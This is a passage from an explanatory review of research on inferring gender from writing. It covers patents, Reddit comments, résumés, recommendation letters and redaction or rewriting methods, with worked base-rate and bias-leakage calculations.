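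When both speakers came from the same episode, GPT-5-mini's error rose to 43.7%, while Llama's hardly changed. Tsaprazlis and colleagues use a shared episode as a stand-in for a shared topic, so the rise suggests that GPT-5-mini's predictions had relied partly on what people were talking about.

General models can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six of them to match three short exam answers about happiness to their writers, a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right and DeepSeek V4 only 23%, against 33% for guessing. The three weakest models reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. In more than half their attempts, they attributed the teenager's formal, hedged answer to the woman.

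Lee chose the texts because they go against stereotype, and three answers are too few to show how often models make this mistake. The test also mixes gender with age. Still, it suggests that a model may rely on a stereotype about hedging or formality, which would lead it to misjudge people whose writing doesn't fit that stereotype.

Neither experiment used professional writing, so they leave open how well a current model would do on a research proposal.

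### What people give away in online comments

In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) predicted Reddit users' self-declared traits from their comments. They used a small language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then trained logistic regression and decision trees on those numbers. The final runs covered more than a million comments. Gender was the easiest of the seven traits to predict, ahead of country, age and four measures of personality.

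The researchers scored the programs by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. For gender, the programs scored 0.25 higher than always guessing the larger group would. If women and men had written equal numbers of comments, always guessing one group would score 0.33 and the programs would have scored about 0.59, which corresponds to being right roughly 59% of the time. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers had chosen communities that looked promising in earlier runs.

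Gender was predictable partly because some people stated it. Agarwalla and Sayer give "I'm a single male" as an example from communities about money, where users describe their jobs and plans. Such communities were among the most revealing overall, but those about feminism did not make gender especially easy to predict. One team in the 2016 PAN contest had its program look for phrases such as "my wife" and "my girlfriend".

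An abstract rarely gives an author reason to mention a spouse. It also leaves less room for personal writing habits, since reviewers and submission guidelines push authors towards standard wording and grammar, and co-authors may rewrite each other's sentences. The technical part of a grant proposal has similar constraints. A personal statement in a job application is closer to a Reddit comment, because it invites people to talk about their lives.

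The amount of text also matters. Many single comments contain no clue to the writer's gender, but in 100 tweets by the same person, weak clues can add up and one revealing remark may be enough. The 84% from the PAN contest is therefore compatible with a much lower figure for single comments.

In the table, the baseline is chance or the score from giving every text the same label.

| Text | Length | Method | Result | Baseline |
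|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and articles (Koppel and colleagues) | About 34,000 words on average, including fiction | Function words and parts of speech | 82.6% | 50% |
| Tweets (Rangel and Rosso) | 100 tweets per author | N-grams and logistic regression | 84.3% | 50% |
| Blogs, after training on tweets (Rangel and colleagues) | Up to 25 posts per author | Logistic regression on style, words and n-grams | 75.6% | 50% |
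| Scientific papers, same authors in training and test (Sarawgi and colleagues) | 450 words | Three-character runs | 91.5% | 50% |
| Scientific papers, new authors (Sarawgi and colleagues) | 450 words | Three-character runs or grammar | 76% | 50% |
| Scientific papers, after training on blogs (Sarawgi and colleagues) | 450 words | Single words | 61.5% | 50% |
| Scientific papers by many authors (Bergsma and colleagues) | Full paper, at least 100 sentences | Words, style and grammar | F1 of 48.2 | F1 of 33.1 |
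| Podcast transcripts, different episodes (Tsaprazlis and colleagues) | About 200 words, compared with 20 utterances | GPT-5-mini, no special training | 62.3% of pairs | 50% |
| Exam answers, age and gender together (Lee) | Under 60 words | Six general models, no special training | 23% to 94% | 33% |
| Reddit comments (Agarwalla and Sayer) | One comment | Small language model with simple classifiers | Macro-F1 0.25 above baseline | Macro-F1 of 0.33 if evenly split |

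## What two-thirds accuracy means for a single applicant

The better of the two programs in the patent study by Gerhardt and colleagues guessed gender correctly about 67% of the time when tested on equal numbers of women and men. In a real applicant pool, the chance that a guess is right also depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who are women. In the patent data, the base rate is 10.2%.

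### A thousand inventors

Take 1,000 inventors in that proportion, 102 women and 898 men, and assume that the program is right 67% of the time for each gender. It would sort them like this:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 68 | 34 | 102 |
| Men | 296 | 602 | 898 |
| Total | 364 | 636 | 1,000 |

Only 68 of the 364 inventors labelled "woman" are women, so that label is right about 19% of the time. The program mislabels about a third of each gender, but there are so many more men that the mislabelled men far outnumber the correctly labelled women. Overall, it classifies 670 inventors correctly, while always guessing "man" would classify 898 correctly, or 90% of the total.

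In a pool of 500 women and 500 men, the same program would label 335 women and 165 men "woman", so that label would be right 67% of the time. In a pool of 90% women, the "woman" label would be right about 95% of the time and the "man" label only about 18%.

Even at the patent base rate, the guess carries some information. A "woman" label raises the probability that the inventor is a woman from 10% to 19%, and a "man" label lowers it to 5%. But for half of the "woman" labels to be correct, the program would need to be almost 90% accurate for both genders.

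The example assumes the program is equally accurate for women and men, which may not be true. It also uses 10.2%, a figure for all eight technical fields, although the researchers tested the program in only two of them.

### What a single word reveals

Some applications reveal the applicant's gender much more clearly than the average one. To measure this, we can divide Gerhardt and colleagues' word ratios by 8.76, which undoes the adjustment for the larger number of men. For "hair", this gives 0.99 applications from women for every one from a man, so a random application that mentions hair has about a 50% chance of being from a woman. For a word with an adjusted ratio r, the probability is r / (r + 8.76).

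| Word | Women's applications per man's | Probability of a woman | Probability if the pool were half women |
|---|---|---|---|
| bra | 3.66 | 79% | 97% |
| jewelry | 1.34 | 57% | 92% |
| baby | 1.28 | 56% | 92% |
| infant | 1.12 | 53% | 91% |
| hair | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |
| clothing | 0.65 | 39% | 85% |
| child | 0.56 | 36% | 83% |
| skin | 0.33 | 25% | 74% |
| learning | 0.17 | 15% | 60% |
| grill | 0.07 | 6% | 37% |
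| beard | 0.05 | 5% | 31% |

"Learning" was among the program's most useful words, yet an application that contains it is still 85% likely to be a man's. The article also gives a conflicting figure for "hair" of almost eleven women's applications for every man's, which would raise the probability that an application containing the word is a woman's to about 92%. But that figure would require an adjusted ratio of about 96, three times the ratio for "bra", so the published 8.66 is more believable.

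Words typical of men reveal little about an applicant's gender in this pool, because an inventor is already 90% likely to be a man. The word "beard" in an application raises that probability only to 95%.

Several words together can reveal more about an inventor's gender than one word can, but we can't just multiply their ratios. Multiplying the ratios for "baby" and "infant" would give a 93% chance that the inventor is a woman. That would be correct only if, among inventors of the same gender, those who wrote "baby" were no more likely than others to write "infant". The two words often describe the same product, so the second adds little information.

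### How much bias could pass through

A simple model can illustrate how much bias might survive anonymity. Suppose reviewers who see names give women scores 10 points lower than men for work of the same quality. The organisation then hides the names, and the reviewers guess each applicant's gender from the text, correctly for 67% of women and 67% of men. Half of the applicants are women.

One kind of reviewer treats the guess as a fact and deducts 10 points from everyone who seems to be a woman. Women lose 6.7 points on average, because the reviewer recognises 67% of them. Men lose 3.3 points on average, because the reviewer mistakes 33% of them for women. The gap between them is 3.4 points, which is 34% of the 10-point gap there would be if the reviewer knew every applicant's gender. For any accuracy a, this share is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1.

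A more cautious reviewer deducts points in proportion to the probability that the applicant is a woman. Someone who seems to be a woman loses 6.7 points, and someone who seems to be a man loses 3.3. The average losses are then:

- Women: 0.67 × 6.7 + 0.33 × 3.3 = 5.58 points
- Men: 0.33 × 6.7 + 0.67 × 3.3 = 4.42 points

The gap is 1.16 points, or 12% of the original. In general, if guesses are right with probability a, the share of the gap that remains is a² + (1 − a)² − 2a(1 − a), or (2a − 1)². The reviewer's uncertainty reduces the gap twice, because the reviewer guesses some applicants' gender wrong and because deductions differ by only 3.4 points between the two guesses.

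At the patent base rate, the cautious reviewer would deduct about 1.9 points from an applicant guessed to be a woman and 0.5 from one guessed to be a man, and only about 5% of the bias would remain. With a reviewer who treated the guess as fact, 34% of the bias would still remain, but 296 of every 364 people penalised would be men.

| Accuracy for both genders | Treats the guess as a fact | Cautious, half the pool are women | Cautious, 10.2% of the pool are women |
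|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 34% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 61% |

These percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any real review. They are based on the assumptions that reviewers guess as well as the program does, that they would penalise equally every applicant they knew to be a woman, that their wrong guesses are unrelated to the quality of the work, and that the cautious reviewer knows the base rate. They also leave out any prejudice against the invention or the wording itself.

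The cautious reviewer in the model also has only a yes-or-no guess. A reviewer who considered how revealing each text was would usually pass on more bias, because "bra" would count for more than "learning". At the patent base rate, the program's yes-or-no label raises the probability that an applicant is a woman only to 19%. A reviewer who penalised only applicants who were more likely than not to be women would therefore never act on that label, but would act on the word "bra".

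### Which women are exposed

Anonymity would protect some women better than others. If a cautious reviewer judged by a single word from the patent data, a woman whose application mentioned a bra would lose 7.9 of the 10 points, compared with only 0.6 for a woman whose application mentioned a grill. Women whose topics or wording are typical of women are the most exposed, while those who work on the same things as most men are well hidden.

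Hiding names would also penalise men who work on typically female topics. A man who designs bras loses nothing when the reviewer sees his name, but in this model he would lose the same 7.9 points as a woman when it is hidden. Anonymity narrows the average gap partly by shifting some of the penalty onto these men.

In the patent data, men filed most of the applications in nearly every subject cluster, so "man" is usually the better guess from the subject alone. Few women seem to work on subjects that would lead a reader to guess that the inventor was a woman.

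A specialist reviewer may start from a different base rate. An examiner who handles only hair products, for example, might see about as many women's applications as men's. The examiner would learn nothing from the word "hair", because every application would contain it, but would already know that each inventor had about a 50% chance of being a woman. Other clues would then be much more informative than they are in the whole patent pool.

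### Errors in the gender labels

All these calculations treat the study's gender labels as correct, but Gender API, the name service that supplied them, makes mistakes. VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring gender from first names*, tested the service on 32,968 cancer-trial authors whose gender they had established mainly from names and web searches. Among those it classified, the service labelled 1.8% of the men as women and 4.5% of the women as men. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, which the patent study cites in support of the service, found higher error rates, of 2.9% for men and 8.7% for women.

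Even the lower error rates matter when most inventors are men. If those rates applied to the patent data, about 90 of every 1,000 inventors would actually be women. The service would label 86 of them correctly and mislabel about 16 men as women, which gives the 102 inventors labelled as women in the data. About one in six of those 102 would be a man.

If these errors had nothing to do with the text, the classifier's accuracy measured against the inventors' true genders would be about 70%, not 67%. If the mislabelled men got patents as often as other men, women's true success rate would be about 50%, not the reported 52%. Both corrections are probably too large, because the patent study left out the least certain names, while the tests included them.

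Some groups are mislabelled more often than others. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared name-based labels with what 19,924 social scientists said about themselves. Genderize.io, a similar service, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. The direction of the errors can also vary. *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias and the outcomes*, a study of peer review, reports a check of one set of labels in which 7.5% were wrong, mostly because men were labelled as women.

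Better software can't remove all of these errors, because people of different genders share names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Even a tool that always chose the more common gender for each name would have been right for only 79.7% of individuals.

Leaving out uncertain names also changes who is in the sample. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) checked gender labels inferred from names against a survey of transit customers. The labels were right for 94% of customers overall, but for an average of 87% of customers with Black and Asian names. The researchers decided against requiring 90% certainty because it would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of colour.

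Wrong labels usually shrink the measured gap between groups. If half the people are women and the errors are random, the measured gap is 2a − 1 times the true gap, where a is the accuracy of the labels. Weighting each person by their probability of being a woman instead gives only (2a − 1)² times the true gap. Pipal and colleagues found the same pattern with race. Among 19,998 North Carolina voters, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats. Labels inferred from names, in some cases with addresses, understated this gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting by probability understated it by 58% to 81%.

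But errors can exaggerate a gap if they are related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. One racial group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points. If a researcher guesses everyone's race from their neighbourhood, the gap appears to be 100 points.

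Something similar could happen with patents. Earlier research found less bias against women whose names did not reveal their gender, and a name-based service is most likely to mislabel or leave out those women. The people it labels as women would mostly have recognisably female names, so the study could overstate the bias that women face on average. Random errors tend to shrink the gap instead, and the patent data alone can't show which effect is larger.

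Non-binary people are missing from all of these calculations. *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* points out that inferring gender from names allows only two categories. Genderize.io was therefore wrong for all 139 non-binary scholars in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues. It was also wrong for 57% of transgender scholars, and nearly all of those it misclassified were also non-binary. A classifier trained on such labels has to label a non-binary applicant a woman or a man, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a reviewer could tell from the text that the applicant is non-binary.

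## Résumés and reference letters with the gender cues removed

Job and university applicants often state their gender on a form, so researchers who study real applications have less need to guess it from names. Several teams have tested redaction on these applications by measuring how well a program can still predict each applicant's gender after the obvious cues are removed.

### Résumés from eight technology firms

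For *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) obtained 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms, along with records of each applicant's stated gender and whether the firm called them back.

Women and men in the pool had often held different jobs, which would help a program tell them apart. So the researchers paired men with women who had the same level of degree, broad field of study, and similar skills and job titles, and whose experience differed by no more than two years. This left 348,000 résumés, half of them from women. Matching lowered the AUC of a TF-IDF classifier only from 0.88 to 0.85.

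They then removed more and more of the text. In the table, each row adds to the deletions above it, and the last column compares only people who applied for the same job, as a recruiter would.

| Deleted from the résumés | Program | AUC | AUC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | TF-IDF | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links | TF-IDF | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Words such as "she" and "salesman" | TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.73 |
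| Hobbies | TF-IDF | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| No further deletions | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The 1,000 most telling features | BigBird, not retrained | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The 10,000 most telling features | BigBird, not retrained | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| The 20,000 most telling features | BigBird, not retrained | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The 40,000 most telling features | BigBird, not retrained | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The starting figure of 0.85 is surprisingly low for résumés with names on them. A TF-IDF classifier has to learn each first name separately and can't use names missing from its training data, so the figure understates what a human reader would know. BigBird, a transformer built for long documents, would probably have done much better, but Parasurama and Sedoc give no score for it on the unredacted résumés. Their results therefore don't show how much redaction lowered BigBird's score.

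BigBird could still predict gender fairly well after the gender cues were removed. If the scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 74%. The better patent classifier reached 67%, without matching for background.

Many of the cues BigBird relied on were obvious, though. The list of gendered words had only 29 entries and left out "his", "brother", "mom", "actress" and "lady", which were all among the program's most predictive words. Other highly predictive words included "grace" and "hopper", presumably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing, and "wellesley", a women's college. "Eagle" and "scout" pointed to men. Greek letters such as "psi" and "zeta" probably came from the names of fraternities and sororities. A more careful editor could have removed most of these words without cutting anything about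 the applicant's work.

Other clues would be harder to remove because they describe what the applicant did. For example, the verbs "founded" and "inspected" suggested a man, while "organized" and "volunteered" suggested a woman.

### Deleting thousands of words

To find out how much they would have to delete to hide gender, Parasurama and Sedoc ranked BigBird's features with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by masking words and recording how the prediction changes. They deleted the top 100 features, then the top 500, and so on up to 40,000. At each stage they also checked a second program, which predicted from the résumé and job details whether the applicant had received a callback.

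The callback program did as well as before until more than 10,000 deletions had lowered the AUC for gender to about 0.7, and then it got worse. Parasurama and Sedoc call it useless once gender was perfectly hidden. They say this happened in the test with 5,000 deletions, but that must be a numbering error, because the AUC for gender was still 0.76 in that test.

A flaw in the design makes the 0.54 much less impressive than it looks. The researchers trained BigBird once, on résumés without names, gendered words and hobbies, and made the later deletions only in the test résumés. If the program had learned to infer gender from the word "ballet", deleting that word would remove the cue it relied on, even if the same résumé mentioned a dance company. A program trained on the shortened résumés could have learned to use the dance company instead. Gender may therefore still have been recoverable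 from the shortened résumés, even though this program failed to infer it. An employer that redacts résumés would presumably train its screening software on redacted ones, so the relevant score is the one after retraining.

It is also uncertain how much removing the gender cues worsens callback predictions. The researchers seem to have trained the prediction program only once too, so it may have failed partly because the gaps left in the text were unfamiliar to it.

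Callbacks are also a doubtful measure of useful content. If the recruiters favoured men, a program that can't detect gender will predict their decisions less accurately. That drop in accuracy is harmless, but the experiment can't separate it from a drop caused by losing real information about skills.

Parasurama and Sedoc also tried keeping the words unchanged and adjusting the numbers that represent them. They used numbers from which earlier researchers had removed a direction that separates words like "he" and "she". With these numbers, a simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

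### Letters about the applicant

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, retrained their programs after each round of deletions. They used 8,992 letters of recommendation for applicants to a US anaesthesiology residency, a hospital training post for new doctors. Of these, 6,205 (69%) were about men and 2,787 (31%) about women.

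The applicants' names had already been replaced with placeholders. The researchers then changed masculine words to feminine ones, so "he" became "she" and "brother" became "sister". They chose not to use "they" because it would have disrupted the grammar. Every letter now appeared to describe a woman, so a program could no longer use pronouns to tell male applicants from female ones. The method would work poorly for human reviewers, who would assume every applicant was a woman unless someone warned them.

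With the gendered words still in place, DistilBERT, a small transformer, identified the applicant's gender in 99.9% of letters. After the change and retraining, its accuracy was 63.3%. For every 1,000 letters, the published rates imply roughly these results:

| | Labelled "female" | Labelled "male" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters about women | 125 | 185 | 310 |
| Letters about men | 179 | 511 | 690 |
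| Total | 304 | 696 | 1,000 |

Always guessing "male" would be right for 690 letters, so DistilBERT's 63% accuracy is about six percentage points below the majority baseline. Alexander and colleagues call 63% "well above chance", which is true only if chance means 50%. In their abstract, they cite an accuracy of up to 68% as evidence of significant leakage, but that is also below the baseline.

The program still labelled letters about women "female" more often than letters about men (40% compared with 26%). Its balanced accuracy was 57%, a result that luck would rarely produce on a test set of about 900 letters. But only 125 of the 304 "female" labels were right, because far more of the letters were about men. A "female" label therefore raised the probability that the applicant was a woman from 31% to 41%.

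If a reviewer treated such guesses as facts, about 14% of any bias would remain, the difference between the 40% and the 26%. A better program might find more signs of gender in these letters, since the transformers were small or old and read at most 512 words or word fragments of each letter.

### Masking the telling words

Alexander and colleagues then looked for the words that still revealed gender. "Humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" pointed to women, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. They masked the ten most telling nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives for each gender, up to 60 words in all, and retrained three programs. They did this once with words chosen by SHAP and once by TF-IDF. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then balanced accuracy.

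| Program | Gendered words changed | SHAP words also masked | TF-IDF words also masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 63.3%, 57.3% | 59.7%, 56% | 61%, 57% |
| RoBERTa | 61%, 55% | 58.5%, 57% | 55.5%, 54% |
| Llama 2 | 61.2%, 56.3% | 69.0%, 50.0% | 68.5%, 49.7% |

Masking barely changed balanced accuracy for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score rose by two points after the SHAP words were removed. With a test set this small, changes of one or two points are probably noise.

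After masking, Llama 2 labelled almost every letter "male", which raised its accuracy to 69% but lowered its balanced accuracy to 50%, no better than chance. Macro-F1, another measure, also fell, and Alexander and colleagues report this as a sign that masking worked. A failure in training seems at least as likely, because DistilBERT still found a signal of gender in the same letters.

The word lists are shaky. The researchers treat "leadership" as a male cue because masking it changed DistilBERT's prediction from "male" to "female" nine times and the other way only three times. Yet their TF-IDF scores rank the word slightly higher in letters about women. "Identifier" and the fragment "identifi" are near the top of the female lists, and evidently come from the placeholder IDENTIFIER. Women's letters must have contained somewhat more of whatever the placeholder replaced, so the redaction left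 a small clue to gender.

Subject matter seems to account for most of the gender signal in the letters. The researchers also sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and trained a program only on which topics each letter contained. Its balanced accuracy was about 56%, almost as high as that of the programs trained on the text itself.

Unlike résumés, these letters are written by referees, who know the applicant's gender and may praise a man's judgement and a woman's warmth for the same work. Redaction can hide the woman's gender from the reviewer but still leave her with the weaker letter. But some differences in wording will reflect real differences between applicants. A letter for a doctor who has served in the army will probably mention it, and combat experience is relevant to anaesthesiology. Alexander and colleagues had neither the applicants' full files nor the selection decisions,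 so they could not tell biased descriptions from accurate ones, or find out whether either affected anyone's chances.

The researchers concede that masking also leaves incomplete sentences in the letters and would suit software better than human readers. They warn that removing every cue would hide some applicants' strengths and important experiences.

### Teaching applications and a language model's ratings

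An AI screener may read the redacted file. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested how redaction affects such a screener's ratings. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They studied 801 applications that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed with software. An assistant who watched the videos judged two-thirds of the applicants to be women.

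The researchers removed names, titles, third-person pronouns, colleges and any mention of being a husband, wife, mother or father. They converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and trained logistic regression to predict gender from it. They found that gender was somewhat harder to predict after redaction, but a program could still do it "quite accurately". They give the scores only in a chart.

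In the *Supplemental Material* to a later version of the study, Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test with a larger embedding model and found little difference in AUC between redacted and unredacted files. The larger model had apparently recovered much of the gender information that redaction had hidden from the smaller one. But the estimates are rough because there were so few applications, and a trained classifier made these predictions, not the language models that rated the applicants.

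The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the job description, résumé and interview transcript and asked for a hiring rating from 1 to 5. They calculated an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. For example, if 30% of women and 25% of men received a 5, the ratio would be 1.2. On the original files, women received the top rating more often than men, though the estimate was imprecise. With a cutoff of 3 or 4, the two groups' selection rates were nearly equal. Redaction changed these ratios relatively little.

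The ratios may have stayed much the same because gender had little influence on the ratings in the first place, rather than because redaction failed again and the model detected gender from the remaining text. Gaebler and colleagues tested that influence by giving the same application a woman's or a man's name and pronouns. In the published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they report that the models slightly favoured women, with hiring rates differing by a few percentage points. The ratios may therefore have mostly reflected differences between the applications, which redaction would not remove.

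### Replacing words with neutral ones

An editor may replace gendered words with neutral ones to avoid the gaps that deletion leaves. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used language models to do this for 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Each application contained a résumé, essays, transcripts and three letters of recommendation.

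One model marked every name and explicit gender cue that referred to the applicant, and supplied male, female and neutral alternatives for each cue. In the neutral version, for example, "he" became "they". Even membership of a fraternity or the Scouts counted as a cue, but the researchers told the models to leave alone interests and professions that merely correlate with gender, such as nursing, engineering and ballet. A second model looked for anything missed, and the first then repaired the errors. The researchers repeated the checks and repairs until almost no files had problems, then dealt with the rest by hand.

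A program trained on the unedited files predicted applicants' stated gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers neutralised the files and retrained the program, its AUC was 0.812. This is stronger evidence than the résumé study's 0.82, because the editing was far more thorough and few obvious cues can have survived.

The 0.812 is also far better than DistilBERT's performance on the anaesthesiology letters. A complete file contains weak clues spread across several documents, including courses taken, past jobs and the applicant's own prose. Isley and colleagues also did not match women and men by background, so part of that score may come from differences in education and career that the admissions committee needed to see.

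*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares deleting cues with replacing them, though in medical text rather than job applications. The researchers used a program to remove cues to sex and occupation from 1,249 short patient descriptions in medical exam questions, then asked GPT-4o-mini to guess each patient's sex. To measure lost content, they had another model judge how many of the original sentences without such cues the edited text still supported.

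| Version of the description | Characters changed | Sentences still supported | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed | 0% | 72% | 0.89 |
| Cues deleted | 2.2% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Cues replaced with neutral words | 1.3% | 71% | 0.73 |
| Passages rewritten by a language model | 51.7% | 47% | 0.72 |

Replacing gender cues hid sex about as well as deleting them and preserved more of the content. It caused some grammatical errors, such as verbs that did not agree with "they". On a set of court judgments, which method hid sex better depended on the language model used to guess it, though the differences were small.

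Both methods can also leave traces that reveal the missing word. Duong and colleagues' program deleted some feminine pronouns because it had no neutral substitute for them, and it did this less often with masculine ones. A reader who knew this could take a gap as a hint that the person was a woman. The program also left pronouns outside its word lists unedited, such as those some non-binary people use, which could make those people easier to identify after editing than before.

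Replacement is harder in languages that mark gender on nouns. Leininger and colleagues had to neutralise German job titles such as "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau", the male and female words for a businessperson, before testing their model-written résumés for less obvious cues.

Swapping each sex cue for its opposite only appears to protect privacy. Duong and colleagues did this, changing "he" to "she" and "wife" to "husband", and GPT-4o-mini then gave the true sex an average probability of 25%. When they told the model about the swap, the figure rose to 77%. Alexander and colleagues avoided this weakness by making all the gendered words female, a change that no rule could reverse.

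### Rewriting whole passages

A language model can also rewrite the text more freely, which might disguise style as well as pronouns. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a common approach. One step uses a model to infer personal attributes from the text, and the next rewrites the text to remove the clues. These steps repeat until the model can infer nothing more or the process reaches a set limit.

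Such systems need rules to stop them from making things up. The instructions that Yan and colleagues adapted for their experiments allow a model to make a statement vaguer but not false. The model may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", or simply to "I", but not to "my wife and I".

The stopping rule has the same weakness as the 40,000 deletions in the résumé study. It shows only that one model can no longer infer gender from the text, and a different model, or a classifier trained on rewritten texts, might still be able to.

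Free rewriting can remove a lot of content. In the patient descriptions, the rewriting system changed more than half the characters and preserved about a third less content than simple replacement did. The two methods hid sex about equally well by AUC, but rewriting revealed more by Duong and colleagues' main measure. Some of the remaining clues are probably medical facts, such as a pregnancy, which no change of style can disguise.

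Rewriting also removes the writer's voice. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude neutralise the tweets of 250 people by removing personal details, cultural references and slang. The neutral versions kept 94.8% of the meaning, as scored by two other models. Claude then imitated each person. Judges preferred its imitations to the person's own writing 49.7% of the time when it worked from the original tweets, but only 13.0% of the time when it worked from the neutral versions. The study didn't test whether gender was still detectable, and tweets contain much more slang than job applications do.

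Losing the writer's voice may not matter in a list of past jobs. It matters more in an admissions essay, because the reviewer may be judging how well the applicant writes, and a rewritten essay would show the model's writing ability instead. In a reference letter, the difference between "outstanding" and "solid" may be the most useful information, and a model that evens out the tone could erase it. Deleting individual words at least leaves the rest of the letter as the referee wrote it.

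### Scoring chosen criteria instead

Isley and colleagues propose a different remedy for software that learns from past decisions. They give the program only the information that admissions staff consider relevant, instead of removing gender cues from the file.

They first showed how such software can inherit bias. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They trained a program to predict the biased scores from the unredacted files, and compared its predictions for male and female versions of the same application. The male version's advantage was approximately:

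advantage = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

Here 2b is the gap the researchers added between men and women. Switching an application's cues from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.912 on average. Men gained 1.15 points when b was 1. When b was 2.5, they gained 3.89 points and almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

The −0.67 means that the program slightly favoured women when the researchers had added no bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that gender was a proxy for relevant qualities missing from the program's data. They think something similar might explain why an Amazon hiring program marked down résumés containing "women's", a result that people usually blame on biased hiring records.

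Redaction removes bias completely on this measure, because the male and female versions of an application become the same text once an editor has neutralised them, and so must receive the same score. But the program can still infer gender from the rest of the file, as the AUC of 0.812 shows, and mark down applications that resemble those of past female applicants. An audit that only swaps names and pronouns would miss this bias.

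As an alternative to redaction, the researchers worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, including grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of each letter's endorsement. GPT-5 models scored every file on these measures, and a program learned to predict the biased scores from those results alone. At every level of added bias, this program selected more women than the one trained on redacted files, and the applicants it selected had higher original scores.

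The test somewhat favours this method, because the researchers designed the measures around what admissions officers look for and then judged quality by those officers' scores. An applicant with an unusual strength that no measure covers would get no credit for it. Drawing up the list of measures also took a lot of staff time, which a small employer might not have.

The method can also leave some bias in place. If women do more public service than men, and past reviewers scored women too low, the program can learn to give public service too little weight, which would lower women's scores.

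## Experiments with generated résumés

Real applications from women and men differ in qualifications as well as wording. To keep qualifications fixed in a controlled experiment, researchers take one résumé, change only the name or a few hobbies, and compare the versions. They need more than one name per gender because a single name may have associations of its own. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) therefore used twelve men's and twelve women's Japanese names for each résumé.

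Yu, Park and Moon (2026) object in *PopResume* that inserting demographic details by hand can break the links between people's traits. A résumé that pairs a woman's name with a typical man's career, for example, may describe a kind of person who rarely applies. Controlled experiments can show that a model responds to a cue, but they don't reliably show how much the cue matters among real applicants.

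Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen résumés. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both uses.

### One profile under forty names

Leininger and colleagues studied résumés written by a language model. They started with 30 profiles from a German job-matching company, whose users answer questions about their skills, education and preferences. The profiles contained no name, age or gender. The researchers combined each profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Every man shared a surname with a woman, such as Marcel and Ramona Popp, and the researchers set every applicant's age to 40. The model then wrote a one-page German résumé for the named person, inventing realistic details where the profile had gaps.

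The researchers then redacted the résumés by deleting the personal details and any other mention of the name. They changed feminine job titles to the basic form, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". They merged pairs such as "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, into "Fach-mann/-frau". Finally, they trained logistic regression on TF-IDF values to predict whether the original name was a man's or a woman's.

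| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy | AUC | Average number of words the classifier used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 11.0 |

Half the résumés had women's names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The same 40 names appeared in the training and test sets, but a classifier that uses only five or ten words can hardly have memorised the quirks of each name.

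Ethnicity left almost no trace in the résumés. Classifiers for telling Turkish names from German ones were 50.0% to 52.1% accurate for these three models. Larger models did not clearly leave a stronger gender signal. Across three sizes of Qwen 3, accuracy rose slightly with size, from 63.6% to 68.7%, but AUC was highest for the middle size.

### How "Fachkraft" revealed women's résumés

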